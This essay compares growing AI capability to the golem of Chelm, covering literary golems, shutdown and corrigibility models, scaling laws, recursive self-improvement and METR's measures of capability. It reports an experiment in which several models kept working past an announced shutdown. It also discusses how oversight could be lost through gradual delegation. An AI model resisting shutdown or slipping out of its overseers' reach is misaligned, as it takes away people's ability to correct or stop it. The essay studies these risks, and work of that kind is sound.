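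In *Golem XIV*, by the Polish science fiction writer Stanisław Lem, published in full in 1981, the golem is a computer that grows in intelligence. The American military builds it to plan strategy, but it loses interest in war and gives scientists lectures on human evolution and on itself. It describes levels of intelligence above its own that no human mind could follow. Eventually it stops speaking, and the people who knew it can only guess why.

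Lem's golem, a computer, also passes beyond its makers' reach, much like the one in the Chelm story, but in the sense that they can no longer understand it. It doesn't crush anyone, and by the end it has little interest in people. A reader could take the book as a warning that a growing machine may become impossible to check long before it does harm, or equally as a sign that a machine that outgrows its makers might leave them alone.

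In their 1993 book *The Golem*, the sociologists Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch argue that science is like a golem, which grows a little more powerful every day. Their golem follows orders and does useful work, but it's clumsy, and without control it may destroy its masters. They took its character from everyday Yiddish, in which a golem is a big, bumbling fool who doesn't know his own strength. The word "truth" on its forehead drives it on, but it doesn't understand the truth.

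Of the older comparisons, this one is closest to the comparison between height and capability, because Collins and Pinch treat the golem's size as power. But they hardly use the growth after introducing it. The rest of the book uses case studies, such as the dispute over cold fusion and the early attempts to detect gravitational waves, to show that experiments often fail to settle arguments between experts. Science would be just as clumsy in this way if it never grew. Collins and Pinch also insist that the golem's mistakes are its makers' mistakes, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of something outgrowing human control.

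### The golem and AI

Recent writers have often compared AI to a golem, but they tend to leave out the golem's growth. In *Out of Control*, an introduction to part of an exhibition at the Jewish Museum Berlin, Bilski (2016) says that nobody can contain the golem's power once someone unleashes it. She considers the golem a fitting metaphor for many of the challenges of modern society. She is probably right, but because the metaphor fits so many challenges, we can't learn much about any one of them from it.

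Gelbin is mainly interested in whether artificial beings resemble us. In Marge Piercy's 1991 novel *He, She and It*, a cybernetic golem called Yod starts as a fighting machine to defend a small Jewish town and becomes a lover and a substitute father. Yod's growth is character development. Gelbin also discusses *Golem*, a 2014 stage production by the British theater company 1927, in which devices have grown into extensions of their owners and can watch them constantly. Gelbin herself asks whether AI will reduce the injustices of race, gender and class or make them permanent.

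Gurley says that AI's rapid development "with little to no guardrails" may inspire new legends, and speed is at least related to growth. But he is predicting what people will tell stories about, and he doesn't say that AI behaves like Elijah's golem.

Ambrus goes furthest, although he was writing about Facebook's algorithms in 2020, before ChatGPT. In his account, the attempt to control the golem is part of what makes it grow. The people who run Facebook respond to each problem by adding more code, for example to prevent another covert campaign like Russia's in the 2016 American election. Nearly every addition also makes the system more capable and more attractive to its users, so there is more to supervise, which requires still more code.

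In Chelm, Elijah doesn't make his golem any taller by trying to stop it, so Ambrus has found a way in which a machine could be worse than the golem. But he supports it with a philosophical argument rather than evidence, and he discusses a competing explanation. The investor Roger McNamee, an early adviser to Facebook's founder Mark Zuckerberg, argues that Facebook became so large because Zuckerberg and his inner circle put growth first when they could have chosen another policy. Ambrus agrees that Facebook's leaders are responsible for what they do with it, but he thinks their choices are only part of the explanation. This disagreement matters a great deal for the golem comparison, because Elijah never chose to make his golem bigger.

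Collins and Pinch describe science as a golem whose power increases daily. Comparing the golem's height to an AI model's capability, and the rabbi's reach to people's control over the model, extends their idea to AI. Neither they nor Gelbin, Gurley and Ambrus argue for this comparison, so it needs its own justification.

### Tiger cubs and owls

AI researchers who want an image of growth usually choose an animal. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, told CBS News in 2025 that we are like someone with a very cute tiger cub. He said you should worry unless you can be very sure it won't want to kill you when it grows up.

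The philosopher Nick Bostrom opened his 2014 book *Superintelligence* with a fable about sparrows who are tired of building nests and decide that an owl could help them, and perhaps also keep an eye on the neighborhood cat. Their elder, Pastus, sends them to find an owl egg or an abandoned chick. A one-eyed sparrow called Scronkfinkle suggests first working out how to tame an owl. Pastus answers that taming sounds very difficult, so they should start by finding the egg and deal with taming afterwards. Most of the flock flies off to search. The two or three that stay behind find owl-taming hard to learn without an owl to practice on, and they worry that the others will return with an egg before they have an answer. Bostrom says nobody knows how the story ends.

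A tiger cub and an owl chick grow into a nature they had from the start. The cub's owner can find out what adult tigers are like, and the adult will have wants that the owner didn't give it. The golem has no adult form and, unlike a tiger, no natural limit to its growth. It stays the same obedient servant, only much heavier, and it kills its maker while doing what he told it to do.

The difference affects what counts as safe. Hinton's worry would be over if we could be sure that the grown tiger didn't want to hurt anyone. That assurance would not have helped Arnold's Elijah, whose golem never wanted to hurt him. He needed to act while he could still reach the letter. The tiger is the better image for an AI system that does harm because it has developed aims nobody gave it, and the golem is better for one that carries out its instructions but has become too powerful for anyone to stop safely.

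Bostrom's sparrows also differ from Elijah of Chelm in that they are about to get an owl with no method for controlling it, whereas Elijah has a method that works from the first day and loses it by waiting. Elijah of Vilna, an eighteenth-century scholar, is closer to Scronkfinkle. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, he told a disciple that he had begun preparing to make a golem as a boy but stopped after seeing a vision.

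Later in 2025, Hinton suggested giving AI systems something like a mother's instincts toward people. A baby and its mother were the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. This might solve the problem of the tiger, since it would change what the grown animal wants. It wouldn't help with the golem, which has no wants and is dangerous because it can fall on someone.

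## How is control lost in the story, step by step?

In Arnold's letter, the golem carries out every order Elijah gives it, including the one that leads to his death. Elijah loses control because he acts too late, and he dies because of where he is sitting when he does.

### A routine that works, and one man who waits

Arnold's other households erase the alef once the golem has outgrown them. This works because people notice when a servant has become taller than they are, and an adult can reach some way above his own head. The forehead of a golem that has just outgrown its owners is therefore still within their reach, and they don't need to know how fast golems grow.

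Elijah has the same kind of golem and the same way of stopping it, but he waits longer to stop it. By then he can't reach the letter on its forehead. Erasing the letter would still work, and the golem still obeys him, so he can order it to bring its forehead down to him. But he is on a bench beneath it, and it has grown so large that its clay kills him when he erases the letter.

Elijah doesn't seem to need a trick. If the golem obeys every order, he could tell it to lie on its back, and then erase the alef while standing to one side. He may have been afraid that it would refuse an order it recognized as its last. If so, he had never found out whether it would let him stop it. Or the storytellers may have wanted the golem to end up on top of him, and a servant pulling off a seated man's boots is in the right place for that. The second explanation seems more likely, since nothing else in Arnold's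 letter suggests that the golem might refuse.

Emden's rabbi acts sooner, because he responds to the growth itself and doesn't wait for the golem to pass a particular size. His golem hurts him, but he can still reach it, and he survives with a scar. Arnold's Elijah has an obedient golem that he can't reach, and he dies. The storytellers may have had their own reasons for these endings, but the difference also makes sense within the plot, because a maker who can touch the name doesn't need the golem's help to stop it.

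### Obedience and the ability to stop

AI researchers have separated these two things formally. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe a system that a person may ask to shut down, and they set three conditions for the person to stay in control:

- Obedience: if the person asks for shutdown, the system shuts down with probability 1.
- Vigilance: the person asks for shutdown whenever, given what they know, they expect letting the system continue to be worse than stopping it.
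- Caution: stopping the system doesn't itself do harm. If 0 stands for a neutral outcome, the expected value of the outcome with the system shut down is at least 0.

They prove that a system which meets all three conditions does the person no harm on balance. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, the vigilant person asks the system to stop, and the obedient system does. In every other case, continuing is at least as good as stopping. So the person does at least as well as if they had always stopped the system. By the caution condition, always stopping the system does no harm.

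Carey and Everitt's proof fails without a condition called caution. They added it because an obedient system could make itself indispensable, and a vigilant person would then have good reason not to ask for shutdown. Elijah's golem creates a similar problem by becoming heavy. If Elijah had known on the bench that the clay would kill him, he could have chosen to die or to leave the golem running. Both choices are bad, even though an obedient golem would have accepted either.

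Vigilance fails earlier, during the wait. Carey and Everitt expect the system to help the person be vigilant, for example by not withholding information. The golem can't speak, but it grows in plain view, so Elijah has the information he needs. A vigilant person may also stop a system more often than necessary. Emden's rabbi may have been wrong to fear for the world, but stopping the golem early risked only the loss of a servant.

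Carey and Everitt's model also covers requests that take effect whatever the system decides, such as pulling the plug on a robot. The alef works the same way, because Elijah can stop the golem without its agreement as long as he can reach the letter. Once he can't reach it, he depends on the golem's obedience.

A system could also shut itself down when it should, without being asked. Carey and Everitt call this *shutdown alignment*, and its advantage is that nobody needs to watch the system all the time. The man made by Jeremiah and Sira comes close to it when he scrapes off his own alef unasked, but Elijah's golem never does anything similar.

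In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues proposed four conditions for a *corrigible* agent, meaning one that accepts correction. As Thorstad (2026) restates them in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the agent tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct or stop it as it changes. The list separates a system's attitude to being stopped from people's continuing ability to stop it. Arnold's golem meets the first two conditions but fails the fourth simply by growing beyond its maker's reach.

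Whether the golem is to blame depends on the wording of the condition. One requirement in *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) is that an agent must not prevent anyone from pressing its shutdown button. The golem never tries to keep Elijah away from the letter, but it grows until he can't reach it. Carey and Everitt point out that the 2015 conditions are partly about what an agent attempts, whereas their own are about how it behaves and what results. The golem is innocent if judged by what it attempts, but it fails if judged by its behavior and the results, which determine whether Elijah lives.

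Much of the argument about shutting down AI is over whether a system would resist. Thorstad thinks the case for a catastrophic shutdown problem needs more assumptions and evidence. He discusses an experiment in which o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 kept working past an announced shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs, and a follow-up in which clearer instructions removed the resistance in three leading models. Elijah's golem already did what he said, so clearer instructions wouldn't have helped him.

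*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) therefore scores access to the off-switch separately from obedience, giving 1 if the button works and 0 if it doesn't. It also argues that a system can accept correction without being of net benefit to people, and vice versa. The off-switch score shows whether a maker can stop the system today. Elijah also needed to know how long he had before the golem grew out of his reach, and his score would have stayed at 1 until that day.

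### A model of growth and reach

A small calculation shows how those days run out. Its numbers are illustrative and come from no version of the story. Suppose the golem is 0.5 m tall on the first day and grows 2% a day, and that Elijah is 1.75 m tall and can reach up to 2.2 m. For simplicity, the letter is at the very top of the golem's head. After *t* days the golem's height in meters is 0.5 × 1.02^*t*, and it passes a reach of *R* meters when

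*t* = ln(*R* ÷ 0.5) ÷ ln(1.02).

For a reach of 2.2 m, that is about 75 days.

The golem gets wider and deeper as it gets taller, so its weight rises with the cube of its height. A human body 1.75 m tall has a volume of roughly 0.07 cubic meters. A golem that size, made of clay at 1,800 kg per cubic meter, would weigh about 126 kg. A golem twice as tall would weigh eight times as much, or about 1,000 kg.

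The last column of the table gives the dates for a golem that grows by a fixed 1 cm a day, the same amount the compounding golem grows on its first day.

| The golem is ... | Height | Weight | Growing 2% a day | Growing 1 cm a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| newly made | 0.5 m | 3 kg | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| as tall as Elijah | 1.75 m | 126 kg | Day 63 | Day 125 |
| out of reach from the floor | 2.2 m | 250 kg | Day 75 | Day 170 |
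| twice Elijah's height | 3.5 m | 1,000 kg | Day 98 | Day 300 |
| out of reach from a ladder that doubles his reach | 4.4 m | 2,000 kg | Day 110 | Day 390 |

At 2% a day, the golem is shorter than Elijah for 63 of the 75 days. If he starts to worry when it becomes taller than he is, as Arnold's households do, he has less than twelve days left to act. That is enough time to erase the letter, but not if he puts it off for two weeks.

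A ladder that doubled Elijah's reach to 4.4 m would give him only 35 more days, because the golem doubles in height every 35 days, whatever its size. Doubling his reach again would add another 35 days. If the bench is 45 cm high, standing on it instead of sitting on it would have given him about nine more days.

If the maker's reach grows 1% a day while the golem grows 2%, he can reach the letter for about 150 days instead of 75. If both grow 2%, he can always reach it. More generally, when both grow by steady percentages and the letter starts within reach, he loses it only if the golem grows faster. Adding a fixed length to his reach each day only delays the loss if the golem keeps growing by a steady percentage. With 1 cm added a day and the golem growing 2%, he loses the letter around day 93.

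Even if Elijah's reach grows as fast as the golem, the golem's weight is still a problem. After 150 days he can still reach the forehead to stop it, but the golem is almost 10 m tall and weighs about 22 tonnes, so he also needs a way to stand clear when it falls.

Linear growth gives Elijah more time. He has 45 days between noticing that the golem is taller than he is and no longer being able to reach the letter. The ladder gives him another 220 days, more than the whole time before he needed it, and adding 1 cm a day to his reach now keeps the letter in reach forever. But the golem weighs the same at a given height under either kind of growth, so if he waits until the letter is out of reach, the golem's fall is just as dangerous. Arnold says only that the golem grows each day, which fits both kinds.

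Planning to stop at the last moment is also risky in this model. If the golem grows 3% a day and Elijah believes it grows 2%, the letter is out of his reach after 50 days, when he still expects to have 25 more.

### Why wait?

A newly made golem in the model weighs 3 kg and can't do much housework. The household has to let it grow to get any use out of it, so erasing the letter as soon as it starts growing would defeat the purpose of making it. The household has to decide when to stop the growth, and the golem's daily help makes it tempting to stop late.

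The golem is most useful just before Elijah loses the ability to stop it. If its work is proportional to its height, it does 27% of its total work in the last twelve of the 75 days. If its work depends on strength, and strength rises with weight, it does about half in those twelve days.

A household could avoid the danger of being crushed by erasing the letter on day 63 and starting again with a small golem. If making a new one takes no time and work is proportional to height, this household gets about 14% less work per day than one that always waits until the last moment. If work is proportional to weight, it gets about 42% less, and more households would be tempted to wait.

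Instead of comparing these averages, Elijah can decide each morning whether to keep the golem for one more day. If he does, he gets another day's work, and on nearly every morning he will still be able to reach the letter the next day. Waiting therefore looks harmless until the day he can no longer reach it. He would do better to choose a stopping date while the golem is small, and to make it early enough that he can still reach the letter if the golem grows faster than he expects.

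His dependence on the golem could make this harder. If the household has stopped doing its own chores, erasing the letter means losing a servant it can't easily replace, much like the indispensable system in Carey and Everitt's argument. The household then has more to lose by stopping the golem, even before the clay is heavy enough to hurt anyone.

This is only one possible explanation for the delay. Arnold gives none, and Grimm calls it carelessness, which requires no calculation. A golem doesn't need to be 2 m tall to sweep a floor, so Elijah may have gained little from the extra size and simply failed to act. A date chosen in advance would help either way, if someone in the house made him keep to it.

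### Four assumptions

The plot depends on four assumptions, and Elijah's position would change if any of them were false.

1. *The growth needs no one's decision.* The golem gets taller whether or not anyone wants it to, and Elijah can stop the growth only by ending its life. If someone had to decide on each day's growth, he could keep a useful golem 1 m tall for as long as he liked, and he would never need the alef to control its size.

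2. *Everyone can see it.* Arnold's households can tell that the golem has outgrown them just by looking. If they could only estimate its height now and then, or if it stooped, the twelve days might be over before anyone knew they had begun.

3. *The maker's reach is fixed.* Elijah's arm is as long on the last day as on the first. If his reach grew as fast as the golem, he would never lose the letter. If it shrank, perhaps because he had let the golem do all his lifting and could no longer raise his arm, he would lose it sooner.

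4. *One maker decides, and he alone pays.* Elijah gets the benefit of waiting, and the clay falls on him, so he has every reason to be careful. He would have less reason if it fell on his neighbors, or if they were growing golems of their own and he didn't want the smallest one in Chelm. The early versions support this assumption only in their endings. Before that, Arnold's golem is a threat to everyone in the house, and Emden's rabbi fears for the whole world.

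## Does AI grow without anyone making it grow?

An AI model stops growing when its makers finish training it. Its parameters then stay the same, however many people use it, until someone trains it further. To build a more capable model, a company has to pay for chips, data and researchers and start another training run, whereas Elijah's golem gets taller without anyone's help. The comparison works better for AI research as a whole, because AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors. In November 2026, outside investigators estimated that one leading company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly for this reason.

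### What makes a model more capable

A *scaling law* is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts a model's *loss*, its average error in guessing the next piece of a text. Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), trained more than 400 models to find out how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more text. They fitted this formula:

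*L* = *E* + *A* ÷ *N*^α + *B* ÷ *D*^β

- *L* is the loss at the end of training, and lower is better.
- *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) in the training text.
- *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- *A* ÷ *N*^α is the extra loss from the model being too small.
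- *B* ÷ *D*^β is the extra loss from training on too little text.

*A*, *B*, α and β are constants that come from the fit.

The formula has no term for time, whereas the golem's height in the earlier calculation depended only on the number of days. A model's loss depends on *N* and *D*, which increase only when someone builds a larger model or trains one on more text.

More parameters and more training data also cost money. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, and about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their recommended ratio by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes about 5.9 × 10^23 operations. Chinchilla outperformed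 Gopher, a model four times its size, on about the same amount of computation.

Unlike the golem, which doubles in height without anyone adding anything, Chinchilla would need far more parameters, text and computation to halve the part of its loss that more parameters and text can remove. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) uses 0.35 as an approximate value for both exponents in the loss formula. To halve *A* ÷ *N*^0.35, the number of parameters, *N*, has to rise by a factor of 2^(1 ÷ 0.35), or about 7.2, and the amount of text has to rise by the same factor. The new model would have about 510 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, and it would need about 52 times as much computation. Halving the avoidable loss again would take another factor of 52.

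Researchers have argued about the fitted values. Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods, and two pointed to increasing parameters and text at the same rate. The third, which fitted the formula directly, gave 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, which implied that text should grow somewhat faster than parameters. Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), repeated the third method and got a significantly different fit, with nearly equal exponents that agreed with the other two methods. The original advice held up when the 2025 re-test varied the assumptions.

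The fitting itself is still open to question. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which starts a search from each of 4,500 combinations of values, chosen entirely by heuristic, and keeps the best result. The "Rashomon effect" in the paper's subtitle means that quite different values can fit the same data about equally well. This matters a lot to a company planning a very expensive training run, but much less for the golem comparison, because under any of these fits the loss falls only when someone adds parameters or text.

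### Chips, money and better methods

World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, citing the research group Epoch AI, reports that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, which is growth of about 3.3 times a year. If the largest training runs used a constant share of that stock, the 52-fold increase calculated above would take a little over three years.

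Companies deliberately pay for AI's growth. Tom's Hardware, using figures the Financial Times compiled, reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before. Much of it is for data centers.

Revenue from AI models now funds part of their development. Benjamin Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of the year, which is 81-fold growth at an annualized rate. Better models attract customers, whose payments can buy chips to train still better models. But this feedback loop depends on executives approving the budget. They have strong reasons to do so, including competition, though they could spend the money on something else.

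The third input is *algorithmic efficiency*, which means getting the same result from less computation. One example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements made the training 33 times faster. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that each 1% of speedup took about 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that failed. If the 1% steps compound, a 33-fold speedup takes about 350 of them, or some 5,600 hours of work.

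METR also gave six AI models the same task, with up to $10,000 each to spend on computation, and they made only small contributions. This shows that the 33-fold gain came from people trying things. It doesn't show how much AI can help with training methods in general, because the models started from contest code that was already highly optimized and the task involved training only one small model.

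### How a finished model can still do more

A model with fixed parameters can do better if it has longer to think. *Reasoning models* write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) credits them with faster progress on three of the four capability measures it examined. But 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI from the Chinese site Huxiu, points out that the extra thinking doesn't change the model that receives the next request.

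Tools and memory can last longer. A *harness* is the software around a model that lets it run programs, keeps its notes and organizes its work. 虎嗅网 describes a system called ELITE that could revise its harness and keep the revisions. Its score on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, rose from 60.0% to 85.6% while the model stayed the same. Another system, AIDE², ran by itself for eight days and found seven improvements.

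For those eight days, AIDE² was a little like the golem, because someone had started it but nobody had to approve each improvement. The likeness is limited because the model inside never changed, and a better harness can only bring out what the model can already do.

Even so, this kind of growth weakens the claim that AI improves only when its maker decides to improve it. After a developer has tested a model and stopped changing it, a customer can build a harness that makes it far more useful. In that case the customer decided to improve the system, and the developer may not find out.

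Parameters usually stay fixed after training, but there is also an exception. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at six US universities. They gave a 27-billion-parameter model access to its own parameters, graded answers to practice mathematics problems, and a workspace with the usual training tools switched off. In eight reported sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on problems it hadn't seen from 57.2% to 63.8%.

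虎嗅网 overstates this result by describing it as eight consecutive rounds of improvement. Every session began with the original parameters, so the gains didn't build on each other as the golem's growth does. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or damaged themselves. Nobody has independently replicated the work, and the researchers want a person to approve every model made this way.

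*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) reviews a wider range of such systems. Some keep useful changes, and a few get better at producing the next change, in limited settings. Wen concludes that the studies don't yet establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

### AI that builds AI

The strongest case for the golem comparison is a loop that involves a whole company. Its AI models write code and run experiments, which helps its researchers produce a better model sooner, and that model then does more of the work on the next one. People call this *recursive self-improvement*, but they disagree about how much of it must happen for the term to apply. Two METR researchers found in a July note (METR, 2026) that some writers use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for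 growth that is fully autonomous. In its *Technical primer* of November 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses it for full automation with no need for human intervention.

By the weakest definition, AI has already begun to grow on its own. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research its model Claude "leads", under human supervision. The share was below 1% in February and 26% in August. Anthropic rated the work with its own models, so an error in how Claude judges research could affect both the work and the score. Anthropic also had not yet found a sustained doubling in its rate of progress. A model can lead a quarter of the work without doubling the pace if that quarter is the easier part, or if the remaining work limits the pace.

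OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March and 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one. OpenAI describes humans as "still central".

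Whether a loop like this sustains itself depends on its strength. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows how to express that strength as a number using *elasticities*. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1%. The overall effect of a loop depends on the product of the elasticities along it.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a 1% more capable AI makes research 0.5% more productive, and 1% more research output makes the next AI 0.6% more capable. Each gain is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 times the one before, so an initial gain of 1% leads to further gains of 0.3%, 0.09% and so on, for a total of about 1.4%. The loop dies out unless people keep adding chips and ideas from outside. If the multiplier were 1.2 instead of 0.3, each gain would be larger than the one before (1%, 1.2%, 1.44%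 and so on).

Cunningham and colleagues' calculation with existing data suggests the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger. The July note describes the calculation as very loose, and the least certain part is how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better training methods. The note also lists reasons an acceleration could fizzle out, including shortages of data, computation or experiments. According to the note, there isn't overwhelming evidence for any of these, and a long and rapid acceleration remains possible.

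Cunningham and colleagues also separate narrow capabilities from broad ones. An AI could become much better at AI research benchmarks without becoming much better at other valuable work. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) gives a related reason for doubt. It compares an AI research agent to a robot that helps pick the low-hanging apples. The first harvest is quick, but it gives little idea of how the robot will manage higher up the tree. Tom Reed, in *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, adds that an AI gets good at solving problems only if it has a source of problems, which he thinks is slow and expensive contact with the real world.

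### Amodei and Naam

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the writer Ramez Naam both published essays on this question in September 2026 and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that he asked AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

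Amodei and Naam disagree partly about definitions. AI can be speeding up AI research, as Amodei says, without the explosion Naam was looking for. But they also expected different things from the data, and OpenAI's later figures favor Amodei. They show a success rate doubling in seven months rather than staying flat, although they may not cover the tasks Naam had in mind.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

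The best evidence so far appeared on November 5, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's investigators spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

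METR was confident that faster growth in training computation hadn't caused the acceleration, and tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of it. On that estimate, Anthropic's pace without AI would have been only about 1.2 times the old one. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* argues that a wave of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but that none of them explains why it has lasted.

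The figure of 1.9 is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast.

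Outsiders can't fully check the result either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing the exact causes of the speedup could show others how to go faster. That worry is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment.

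Still, earlier estimates of the acceleration were also rising. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, traces them from at least 1.5 times in the documentation for one Anthropic model, about six weeks before METR's report, to about 1.7 for another and then METR's 1.9. METR's number is higher partly because it includes the unreleased models. For tasks that are easy to check, an acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times, METR's overall range, seems likely. There is much less evidence for other work.

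The result also bears on a commitment in Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes this as overall progress at twice the fastest rate the company had sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks the company already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes a similar disagreement about the models Anthropic had in July. METR agreed that the models posed little risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

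If the threshold requires a sustained doubling in overall capability, the case is close, and an estimate of 1.9 on easily checked tasks isn't enough to decide it. But Anthropic's September finding of no sustained doubling is now out of date as a guide to the company's current pace.

Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. That result depends mostly on whether the acceleration does compound. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the assessment and had no confidence in that conclusion. A pace that has doubled once may double again, or it may stay at its new level, for example because AI has already made the easiest improvements.

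### Where people still decide

METR judged that AI helped mostly as an assistant to human researchers, although it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. McCandlish understood METR to conclude that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. At the end of November, AISI still described people as setting research priorities and judging which results to pursue.

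People also slow the work down. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the slow parts of a process limit the gain from speeding up the others. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, though METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence. But even if AI made half of all the work 12 times faster, the whole would go only about 1.8 times as fast, because the other half would take as long as before.

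An obvious way for a company in that position to speed up is to let AI do the reviewing too. It could give up control of its research without ever deciding to, by handing over one slow step at a time, each for a good practical reason, much as Elijah could keep his golem for one more day.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control of AI. The Decoder summarizes its three scenarios: progress may stall, gains may compound while people keep setting the direction, or AI may take over the whole process. Anthropic places itself in the second scenario, and AI would grow like the golem only in the third.

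If everyone at an AI company today stopped making decisions for a month, training runs already under way would finish, and agents already at work would carry on until they ran out of tasks or money. After that, the company's AI would not get more capable until people came back to choose and pay for the next project. A golem that grew 2% a day without anyone's help would be 81% taller by the end of the same month.

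AI would grow like the golem if AI systems chose the research, ran the training, judged the results and started again, using chips and electricity that someone had already agreed to pay for. People might still have to approve every new model. But if they did so because they could no longer judge it, or because stopping would cost too much, the growth would hardly depend on their decisions.

Anthropic has called for a verifiable international way to slow or pause the development of the most capable AI. Today such a pause would mostly mean that companies didn't start the next training run. If AI came to grow on its own, like the golem, pausing it would require someone to shut off the computers.

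## Can AI's growth be measured in time to act on it?

An AI model's capability isn't visible like a golem's height, so researchers infer it from tests. The tests leave little doubt that capability is growing fast, but they are much worse at showing how close a model is to any particular level. For much of 2026, they became less precise as the models improved.

### How METR gets a time horizon

The best-known measure is the *time horizon*, which Kwa and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) to express what AI can do in human terms. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR works it out in four steps:

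1. Collect tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed. The January 2026 version has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. Pay skilled people to do the tasks, and average the times of those who succeed. For tasks without a reliable time, use an estimate.
3. Have the model attempt each task several times.
4. Fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to the length of the task, and find where it crosses 50%.

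The curve has this form:

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β)

- *p* is the model's predicted chance of success.
- *t* is the time the task takes a person.
- *h* is the 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 1 ÷ 2.
- β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, *h* is 11 hours 59 minutes and β is about 0.6. On that curve, the model succeeds at just over 80% of tasks that take a person one hour of work, 66% of four-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks.

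The method works only if tasks that take people longer also tend to be harder for models. METR's blog post *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which shares the paper's title, reports that they do. Models at the time could usually complete the single steps but had trouble stringing many together.

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, not to how long a model can work alone. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page for new results, explains that agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. It also compares the people who set the times to new hires or freelancers, because they have about five years' experience on average but don't know the project. Someone who did could finish sooner.

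### From minutes to a working week

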